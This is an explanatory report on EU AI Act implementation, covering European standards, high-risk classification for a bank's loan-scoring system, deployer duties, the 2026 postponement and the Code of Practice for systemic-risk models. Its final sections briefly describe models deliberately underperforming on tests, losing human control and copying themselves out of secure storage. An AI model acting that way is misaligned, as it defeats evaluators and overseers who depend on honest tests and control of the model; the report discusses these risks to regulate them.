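The EU often uses international standards to support its laws, and it left open the option of doing so for AI. But the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) ruled out international standards that conflict with the AI Act's purpose and definitions. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said it had assessed ISO/IEC 42001 against Article 17, the act's rules on quality management. It found that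 the two differ fundamentally in their concept of risk and in the purpose of their management systems, and judged the standard unsuitable.

ISO's definition of risk depends on the organisation's objectives, while the act covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so the two can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the bank builds a second system that uses a language model to score loan applications, which is a high-risk use under the act. Each year it wrongly refuses 200 of 10,000 creditworthy applicants. The bank loses €150 in profit on each, or €30,000 in total, and a second check by staff would cost €80,000. If the bank's objective is profit, it should accept the errors and save €50,000. Under the act, that saving does not reduce the harm to the 200 people who go without a loan they should have had, and the harm is more serious if most of them belong to one ethnic group.

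In a conscientious bank, this contrast would be smaller than the texts suggest. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment, so the 200 people would appear in the bank's documents, and the bank could make fair treatment one of its objectives. But the bank chooses those objectives and decides how much weight to give the impact assessment. A law that protects applicants from the bank cannot leave those decisions to the bank, so the Commission's decision seems right.

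A company that sells worldwide may now need both the international and the European systems. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, recommend reusing international clauses wherever possible and writing new ones only where European law has no international equivalent. Much of the work for a 42001 certificate, such as logs, internal audits and supplier checks, should therefore still be useful in Europe.

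### The European committee and its drafts

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards. These are two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 European countries. They set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. The Commission first requested standards in May 2023 and replaced the request in June 2025, after the act became law. The new request covers ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking that a system meets the law). The request applies to high-risk systems, not to general-purpose models as such.

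JTC 21 missed its deadline of 31 August 2025, which fell ten weeks after the new request. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission called the standards "long-overdue" that autumn. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late.

The quality management standard was the first to be ready. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over an AI system's whole life. It is for organisations that provide AI systems, so a bank would need it if it built its own loan-scoring system but not if it only used one it had bought. The draft was called prEN 18286 until CEN and CENELEC adopted it as EN 18286 on 12 July 2026.

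The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is more directly about risk assessment but is less complete. Finland's standards body, SFS (2026), collected comments on it from 10 May to 9 July, and according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German consultation ran until 11 November. The draft can still change, and it refers to another unfinished standard for some of its requirements.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the text of the May draft, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including damage to property or the environment that can affect them. It expressly excludes managing risks that organisations themselves face. Its steps largely match those of ISO 31000, but the draft is more specific in places. The provider must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, test the system according to a written plan and add safeguards in a set order of preference. The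 draft sets criteria both for individual risks and for the system as a whole, and requires the overall residual risk to be judged separately from each remaining risk.

All the records go into a "risk management file", a term the draft takes from the standard for medical devices. The separate judgement of overall risk is a useful addition to a simple register. The loan-scoring system might have acceptable rates of wrong refusals and unexplained decisions, and an acceptable delay for appeals, yet be unacceptable overall, because a wrongly refused applicant who receives neither a reason nor a quick appeal has no practical remedy.

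Like NIST's framework, the draft does not specify acceptable levels of risk. Bisconti and Galisai also think acceptable levels depend on the use, so they propose general standards to define the methods and evidence, and additional standards for particular sectors to set the limits. For the loan-scoring system, a banking standard could set the highest permissible rate of wrong refusals and the largest permissible difference between groups. Luxembourg's July list of JTC 21's main drafts includes none for banking.

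They also suggest how to test a model that gives different answers to the same question. A laboratory would first fix the software version and the random settings to obtain a baseline. It would then vary the wording and the operating conditions, and report how much the error rate changes. The result is reproducible if a second laboratory finds a similar error rate and spread, even though the individual answers differ. For the loan-scoring system, a rate of wrong refusals that stayed between 1.8% and 2.2% would be more useful evidence than a single figure of 2%.

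The absence of limits could still cause difficulties when the Commission reviews the final text. When about a dozen officials reviewed all the existing drafts in February 2025, the level of technical detail was one of their main concerns. The Commission's checklist requires a standard to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, with reproducible tests that show compliance objectively. The provider's freedom to choose its own criteria is hard to reconcile with these requirements. The draft reduces the problem by requiring objective criteria, and it includes an annex on the evidence for them. A provider that tolerated 2,000 wrong refusals would therefore at least have to give grounds that an authority could examine.

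### What a listing in the Official Journal changes

A standard adopted by CEN and CENELEC gains special legal status only if the Commission finds that it covers the legal requirements and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. To assess coverage, the Commission uses an annex that matches the standard's clauses to articles of the act. Once the reference is published, a provider that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements, which is known as a presumption of conformity. EN 18286 reached this stage on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

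The presumption changes who has to prove what. If an authority asks how the bank controls changes to its loan-scoring system, a bank with its own method must show that the method satisfies Article 17. A bank that follows EN 18286 can point to the relevant clause and its records. The authority can still object that the bank didn't follow the clause, or produce evidence that the bank broke the law despite following it. Bisconti and Galisai write that the duty to comply remains and the burden of proof shifts, which is more precise than the Commission's statement to the Ombudsman that manufacturers who rely on a listed standard are "automatically deemed compliant".

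Using a harmonised standard is voluntary, and the presumption extends only to the requirements the standard covers. In early December 2026 the bank could therefore claim the presumption for its quality management but not for its risk assessment, because prEN 18228 was still a draft. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not help the bank claim it either, though the records behind the certificate could serve as ordinary evidence.

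If JTC 21's standards are inadequate, the act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications". The Commission said in February that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if it found the finished standards deficient. It also mentioned guidance as a way to fill gaps in the meantime.

### Who writes the standards

One annex of prEN 18228 discusses how to set acceptability criteria for interference with fundamental rights. Deciding how many wrongful loan refusals a society should tolerate is a different kind of question from those standards committees have long settled, such as how thick a cable's insulation should be. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It argued that because harmonised standards form part of EU law, as the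 Court of Justice held in 2016, the public should know who drafts them and whom the drafters work for.

The Commission replied that the work needs technical expertise from industry, and that companies are the standards' main users. It said strict conflict-of-interest rules, like those for its own expert groups, would exclude AI providers. It also pointed to the other participants. An association of small businesses leads the working group for the risk and quality management standards, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and says it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Anyone in a member country can comment during the public enquiry, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025)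 explains. After a standard is listed, the European Parliament or a member state can object to it.

Corporate Europe Observatory and the European Commission disagree about who makes up most of JTC 21. In January 2025 the Observatory counted 55% of the committee's members as representing companies or consultancies. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients. Outsiders cannot resolve the disagreement, because the committee's internal platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations.

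Influence depends on who can afford to attend meetings for years, so a headcount would be a poor measure of it. The Commission gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year and ANEC €1.37 million for their work on all European standards, of which AI is a small part. In slides for a CEN-CENELEC seminar in January 2026, ETUC complained that only "professional" standardisers could afford to take part, and that its right to give an opinion had "limited teeth".

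The Commission's defence is convincing for technical matters such as the format of a log, where a provider's engineers know what is feasible. It is less convincing for limits on acceptable harm to rights, because knowing how to build a loan-scoring system doesn't give anyone special authority to decide how many people it may wrongly refuse. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, similarly wants standards to remain technical tools and not to regulate workers' rights.

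The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to its *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Two days later it published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a request for more openness that the Commission does not have to follow.

The Commission had already proposed wider changes to standard-setting in October. They include clearer deadlines, easier participation for small firms and clearer rules on common specifications, and are meant to cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). A shorter process might also help the unions and consumer groups, because the Commission's evaluation found that the length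 of the work and the cost of following it were among their main obstacles.

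## The EU AI Act's assessments for high-risk uses, 2024 to 2026

The European standards support the AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024. The Act's most detailed duties concern high-risk systems. Providers will have to manage the risks of these systems and show that each one conforms to the law, and some deployers will have to assess the effects on people's rights. None of these duties applies yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. A bank planning a system now still needs to know whether these duties will cover it.

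### When a language model becomes high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The product rule covers safety components of goods that need an outside check under EU product law, such as some medical devices. The use rule covers the uses listed in Annex III of the act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sort these uses into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The list is exhaustive, though the Commission can amend it.

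The deciding factor is the purpose that the provider intends, including what it promises in its instructions and advertising. Applied to a bank's possible uses of a language model, the rules give these results:

| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about opening hours or card fees | No | The use is not on the list |
| Filing loan applications by type of loan | Probably not | A narrow procedural task, with no judgement of the applicant |
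| Scoring people who apply for a loan | Yes | The list includes creditworthiness |
| Recommending a decision that a clerk then makes | Yes | The recommendation influences the decision |
| Scoring companies from their accounts | No | The entry covers only natural persons |
| Ranking job applicants | Yes | The list includes recruitment |

Adding a clerk to oversee a system does not take it off the high-risk list, because the Commission treats human oversight as a duty for high-risk systems, not as grounds for exemption. The bank's assistant could also become high-risk. If the bank advertises that customers can ask the assistant whether they would qualify for a loan, and it answers from their income and debts, it is probably assessing creditworthiness.

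Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it does not materially influence decisions. The system must meet one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects deviations from past decisions without replacing human review, or does preparatory work. Software that polishes the wording of a clerk's finished refusal letter could qualify. A system that profiles people is never exempt. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example their economic situation, so a tool that scores loan applicants cannot qualify.

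Under the draft guidelines, splitting a system into parts does not keep it from being classed as high-risk. For example, one agent might extract income from payslips, another compare it with the bank's lending rules and a third draft the decision. The first might count as procedural by itself, but the guidelines treat the three as one high-risk system because together they influence the outcome.

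The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasons, register the system and show the documents to an authority on request. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) wants the exemption read narrowly and its use monitored closely. That seems wise, since a provider that exempts itself avoids every other duty in this part of the act. The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities will probably follow them. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act with authority.

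### Taking on a provider's duties

A bank that buys a finished loan-scoring system is normally only its deployer. Article 25, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes a company the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The third condition matters most for language models. A bank that licenses a general-purpose chatbot and instructs it to score loan applicants takes on the provider's duties, even though it did not train the model.

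The original provider must then supply technical documentation, details of known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use can therefore leave the bank responsible for all the duties with little of the information. The bank is in a better position if it builds its own scoring system around a rented model, because the act requires a written agreement specifying the information and access the model's supplier will provide.

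### The provider's risk management under Article 9

Article 9 requires a process that runs for the system's whole life. For the loan-scoring system, the bank as provider would work through these steps:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when staff use the system as intended, such as wrongly refusing people with irregular incomes.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, such as applying a score designed for car loans to mortgages.
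3. Add risks that emerge from monitoring after launch.
4. Adopt measures against the risks, starting with changes to the design, then controls for what the design cannot remove, then information and training for users.
5. Judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

Providers must test a system before launch against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have set in advance. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the bank lets the system wrongly refuse at most 2% of creditworthy applicants, and lets this rate differ by at most one percentage point between applicants born in the country and those born abroad. It tests the system on 5,000 past borrowers who repaid their loans.

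| Group | Borrowers tested | Wrongly refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the country | 4,000 | 60 | 1.5% |
| Born abroad | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% |
| All | 5,000 | 90 | 1.8% |

The system meets the limit on the overall rate but exceeds the limit on the gap, which is 1.5 points. But the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.4 to 2.6 points, so the true gap may be within the limit. The interval for the overall rate reaches about 2.2%, so the true rate may be above its limit. Article 9 does not specify whether the estimate or the whole interval must meet the threshold, so the bank should also decide this before it tests. The sample is also limited to people who received a loan, so the test leaves out good applicants whom clerks wrongly refused in the past.

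The article sets no maximum rate, and the provider judges what is acceptable. It also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a branch has too few staff to question the scores, the provider can warn about the problem but cannot hire anyone, so the deployer has to deal with it.

### Who checks conformity

Before launch the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which covers risk management, data, documentation, logs, oversight and accuracy. Who performs it depends on the kind of system:

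| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, including credit scoring | The provider alone |
| Biometric systems | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever assesses the product under existing product law, often a notified body |

A notified body is an independent firm that a member state has approved to carry out such assessments. No notified body assesses loan-scoring systems. The bank examines its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system. China's authorities test a public chatbot before launch, but no European official has to see the bank's scoring system at that stage. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other listed uses.

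The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A new version of the underlying model could easily qualify, so a bank that rents its model should try to get a contract that fixes the version.

### The deployer's duties under Article 26

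The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. Employers must inform workers before using such a system on them.

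If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authority. It must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If monitoring showed that the scoring system was refusing applicants because of their ethnic origin, the bank would therefore have to report it. Banks satisfy the general monitoring duty if they comply with the governance rules in financial services law.

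### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires a further assessment from some deployers before first use. The requirement applies to public bodies and private providers of public services, for all listed uses except critical infrastructure. It also applies to any company that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A private employer that ranks job applicants with a language model does not have to do this assessment, although a wrong rejection can deprive someone of a livelihood.

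The deployer must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what specific risks they face, how humans will oversee the system, and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It can refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment. It must then notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the act, of the results. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve them, so the deployer can start using the system without waiting for a reply.

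*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), a paper from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises this design for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. Both criticisms are fair. Article 27 does not oblige the bank to consult any of the people it may refuse, and a deployer can report a serious risk to the authority and still use the system.

On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft of the questionnaire that deployers will have to use. The Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* explains that its AI Office wrote the draft with help from FRA, and that the questions follow the order of Article 27. An explanatory notice covers who must do the assessment and when. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December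 to try the template on one of their own systems. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, had asked for public consultation during the template's development. The trials may be more useful than written comments, because they can show whether a bank and a benefits office understand a question the same way.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a broader method called HUDERIA. Its committee on AI adopted the method in November 2024 to support the Council's AI treaty. HUDERIA has four parts: an analysis of the context to find risk factors and decide how much assessment the system needs, engagement with the people affected, an assessment of the risks and impacts, and a plan to reduce them and provide remedies. The assessor rates each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and likelihood.

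| | Article 27 | HUDERIA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | A duty for certain deployers from December 2027 | Voluntary guidance |
| Subject | Effects on fundamental rights | Effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Starting point | The law has already classed the use as high-risk | The assessor first examines the context |
| People affected | The deployer must identify them | The assessor should also involve them |
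| Outside check | Notification to an authority | None built into the method |

HUDERIA would probably produce the better assessment of the loan-scoring system, because people the bank has refused may know of harms that its staff would miss. The bank could use HUDERIA to prepare its answers to the Commission's questionnaire.

Comparing harms to different rights remains difficult under either approach. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, gives unofficial advice to EU-funded researchers. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. Like the override in Barberá's form, this keeps mild ratings from hiding a grave one.

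### The postponement of July 2026

Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the start of the duties for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the regulation narrowed the definition of a safety component, so software that only assists users or improves performance counts only if its failure would endanger health or safety. Most transparency duties still began in August 2026, so customers must be able to tell that the bank's assistant is an AI system.

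The main argument for the delay was that companies did not have what they needed to comply. The risk management standard was still a draft, and the European Commission had missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for the classification guidelines, publishing a draft only in May. A bank that built its risk management in early 2026 might have had to rebuild it a year later. More than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said it also wanted to lighten regulatory burdens and make Europe more competitive.

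FRA (2025), by contrast, called for timely implementation, arguing that rules protecting rights build public trust and give businesses legal certainty. The agency found that many people who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to systematically assess risks to fundamental rights. Supporters of the delay could cite this as evidence that companies need guidance first, but a deadline also gives companies a reason to learn, and loan applicants go without the act's protection during the delay.

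The delay also enlarges an exemption for older systems. The act will cover high-risk systems launched before the new starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that launches its scoring system in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties until it significantly changes the design. The exemption may not last long for a system that uses a language model, since providers regularly retire old versions, but it gives companies a reason to launch just before the starting date.

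The case for postponing the provider's technical duties is strong because late standards left uncertainty, but the case for postponing deployers' duties is weaker. A bank doesn't need a European standard to appoint a competent person to oversee loan decisions or to tell applicants that it uses AI, so those duties could have started on time. The new dates are fixed, so the provider's duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

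### National enforcement

Member states are mainly responsible for enforcing the high-risk rules, though the Commission's AI Office supervises some systems whose provider also makes the underlying model. Each country must name at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors notified bodies, and at least one market surveillance authority, which can demand documents, order corrections and have a system withdrawn. For a bank's loan-scoring system, the market surveillance authority is normally the national financial supervisor, which is already familiar with the bank.

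Countries had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and many, including Germany, missed the deadline. On 18 November 2026, national representatives shared their experience of market surveillance at a meeting of the AI Board, where governments coordinate their work on the act (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The postponement to December 2027 gives late countries more time to hire people who can examine a language model, but a country that names an authority without hiring such people will not be ready by then.

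The maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties, or a deployer's duties under Article 26, is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. The maximum is €7.5 million or 1% for giving an authority false information, and €35 million or 7% for using a prohibited form of AI. In the act as passed in 2024, the 3% fine did not cover Article 27, so the penalty for skipping the rights assessment depends on each country's own rules.

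Each country also decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. A benefits office that uses a language model to recommend refusals must assess the effect on claimants' rights, but in some countries it may face no fine if it doesn't.

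## The EU's rules for the most capable models and their first enforcement, 2025 to 2026

The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses do not apply until December 2027, but its rules for general-purpose AI models already do. They bind the company that develops the model behind the bank's assistant. The European Commission enforces them through its AI Office. The strictest rules concern systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. These rules take their method largely from documents that AI developers had begun to write voluntarily.

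### Voluntary frameworks and promises

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind issued similar documents over the next eight months. In these safety frameworks, a developer lists dangerous abilities that a future model might have, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and commits to specific safeguards if a model has them. The developer makes these decisions before it has a finished product waiting for release.

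At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks of this kind. They also promised to define when a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. The G7 countries relied on reporting instead. Their Hiroshima Process produced a code of conduct for developers in October 2023, and since February 2025 companies have been able to describe how they follow it in a standard questionnaire. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the answers without auditing them.

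By September 2025 some frameworks had gone through several versions. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, listed version 2.2 of Anthropic's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, as well as frameworks from OpenAI, Meta and xAI. A company could rewrite its framework whenever it liked, and no authority could object if it lowered a standard. The EU kept the method of having companies write their own frameworks, but added a regulator. California also now requires large developers to publish a framework.

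### The threshold for systemic risk

Article 53 of the AI Act covers every provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the main duties as writing technical documentation, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. Providers must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, so the bank has a legal basis for asking about known weaknesses.

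Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including through red-teaming; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Under the act, a risk is systemic only if the harm has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products that use the model. A model that helped criminals attack hundreds of banks could pose a systemic risk, but a wrong card fee is not one, even if the assistant repeats it in thousands of conversations.

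The act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common estimate of that number is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training one with 200 billion parameters on the same text takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵, which is over it. The provider of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission, but can argue that the model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission can amend the criteria as the technology develops.

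In July 2025 the threshold covered every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Computing power is a convenient trigger because a developer can calculate it before testing the model, but it is a poor measure of danger. A small model trained on a larger one's answers can acquire many of the same abilities with far less computing. The act partly allows for this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold on other evidence, such as its abilities or number of users.

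### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The details of how to assess a systemic risk are in a voluntary Code of Practice rather than in Article 55. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk.

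Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which makes Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta is still subject to Article 55, because refusing the Code does not exempt a company from the act.

Signing the Code brings a modest legal benefit. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity, and the Commission's current request for standards does not cover general-purpose models as such. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence. A provider that has not signed must show the Commission that its own method is adequate. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually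 Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories can expect more trust and other providers can expect more requests for information. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

### Writing the framework and identifying risks

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework. This describes how the company will assess risks, when it will run quick checks during development, what level of risk it will accept, which safeguards it will need as the model becomes more capable, and who is responsible. The company must also forecast when one of its models will exceed the highest risk level that any of them has reached so far. That forecast could give the AI Office some warning, which a report on a finished model would not.

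The company must complete the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The company then reviews the framework at least once a year, checking whether the method is still adequate and whether staff have followed it.

Next, the company identifies the systemic risks of the particular model. Four are compulsory:

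- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack, or makes an attack much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

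The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, discrimination and the concentration of power. A company has more freedom with these risks because it decides whether each one is systemic for its model.

For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. For cyber offence, a scenario might start with a criminal group that has ordinary skills and access to the public version of the model, and end with payment systems out of service in several countries. Evaluators use the scenario to decide which of the model's skills to test and whose resources to match.

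### Evaluating the model

The company then collects evidence from past incidents, expert interviews and tests of the model. Its evaluations must produce results that are accurate under test conditions, are a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test, and can be reproduced by other researchers.

A test can underestimate a model if the evaluators give it too little computing time or poor tools. The model may also recognise the test and perform badly on purpose. Under the Code, evaluators should therefore draw out the model's full abilities, at least as well as the people in the misuse scenario could. They should also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because a refusal could otherwise hide an ability that an attacker would later unlock. The Code's guideline for evaluation time is at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

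Outside evaluators who are financially and managerially independent of the company must also test the model. The Code allows two exceptions. The first applies if the company searches for qualified evaluators and finds none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second applies if the model is no more capable or risky than a "safe reference model". A model launched before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, if the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The second exception is reasonable for small new models, but the most capable models of 2026 are too far ahead of those of mid-2025 to qualify.

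After launch, the company must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access for further research. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its published rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

The company uses all this evidence to estimate the probability and severity of each harm. It can give its estimates as numerical ranges, a risk matrix or a single word such as "moderate", so two companies could both fulfil this commitment with estimates that nobody can compare.

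### Risk tiers and safety margins

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company divides it into tiers, based mainly on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond the model's current abilities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk but have to define it beforehand, so they cannot adjust it to suit a launch. This protection is incomplete because a company can still revise its framework, though it would have to record how and why, and the AI Office would see the change.

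The company must also leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that the provider of the bank's model tests it for cyber offence with 100 tasks. Under the provider's framework, a model that completes 60 moves to the next tier, which calls for stronger safeguards. The provider's team gets the model to complete 52, and outside evaluators with better tools get it to 57.

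| Who tested the model | Tasks completed | With a margin of 5 (limit 55) | With a margin of 10 (limit 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's team | 52 | Current tier | Next tier |
| Outside evaluators | 57 | Next tier | Next tier |

Based only on its own team's result, the provider could avoid the stronger safeguards by choosing the smaller margin, because the Code requires an "appropriate" margin without specifying its size. Statistical error alone would justify a margin of ten points here, since the 95% confidence interval for 52 successes in 100 tasks runs from about 42% to 62%. The outside test removes this choice in this case, which is a good reason for the Code to require outside testing.

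If the risk is unacceptable, the company must not proceed until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. It can filter requests, train the model to refuse, or limit access to vetted users. It must also protect the model from theft. Its security goal must at least cover a team of about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. The company must also guard against insiders, which under the Code include an AI model that tries to copy itself out of secure storage.

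### The report to the AI Office

A company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time its model goes on sale. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable, how large its safety margins are and what would invalidate that conclusion. The report also includes the evaluation results, any reports by outside evaluators, and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can use the examples to judge whether a test was realistic, but five would rarely reveal an uncommon failure.

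A company can launch a model without the AI Office's approval, whereas China's regulator must give its approval before launch. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full version.

The company must update the report when the report's reasoning no longer holds, for example because the model has gained new tools. For its most capable models, it normally does so at least every six months. The public may see only a summary, which the company has to publish only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The bank will therefore usually know less about the model than the AI Office does.

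### The four responsibilities

Under Commitment 8, a company must divide the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. The Code describes an arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient for large companies:

| Responsibility | Task | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to incidents | Executives in charge of research or products |
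| Support and monitoring | Help with risk management, check it and conduct assessments | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the process is adequate | The head of internal audit or an equivalent, with outside help where appropriate |

The separation resembles the independent validation in SR 11-7, the old American guidance for banks. An executive whose bonus depends on a launch date should not be the only person to judge whether the launch is safe. But the Code does not give the chief risk officer a veto, so a chief executive could launch over the officer's objection.

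The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and encourage employees to raise concerns. In October 2026 the European Commission published a study of this commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. It concludes that the division of responsibilities needs clarifying more than the rules on resources and culture do, and provides a detailed checklist for that division.

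### Reporting serious incidents

When a model contributes to serious harm, the deadline for a first report depends on the kind of harm. The time allowed is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
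| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

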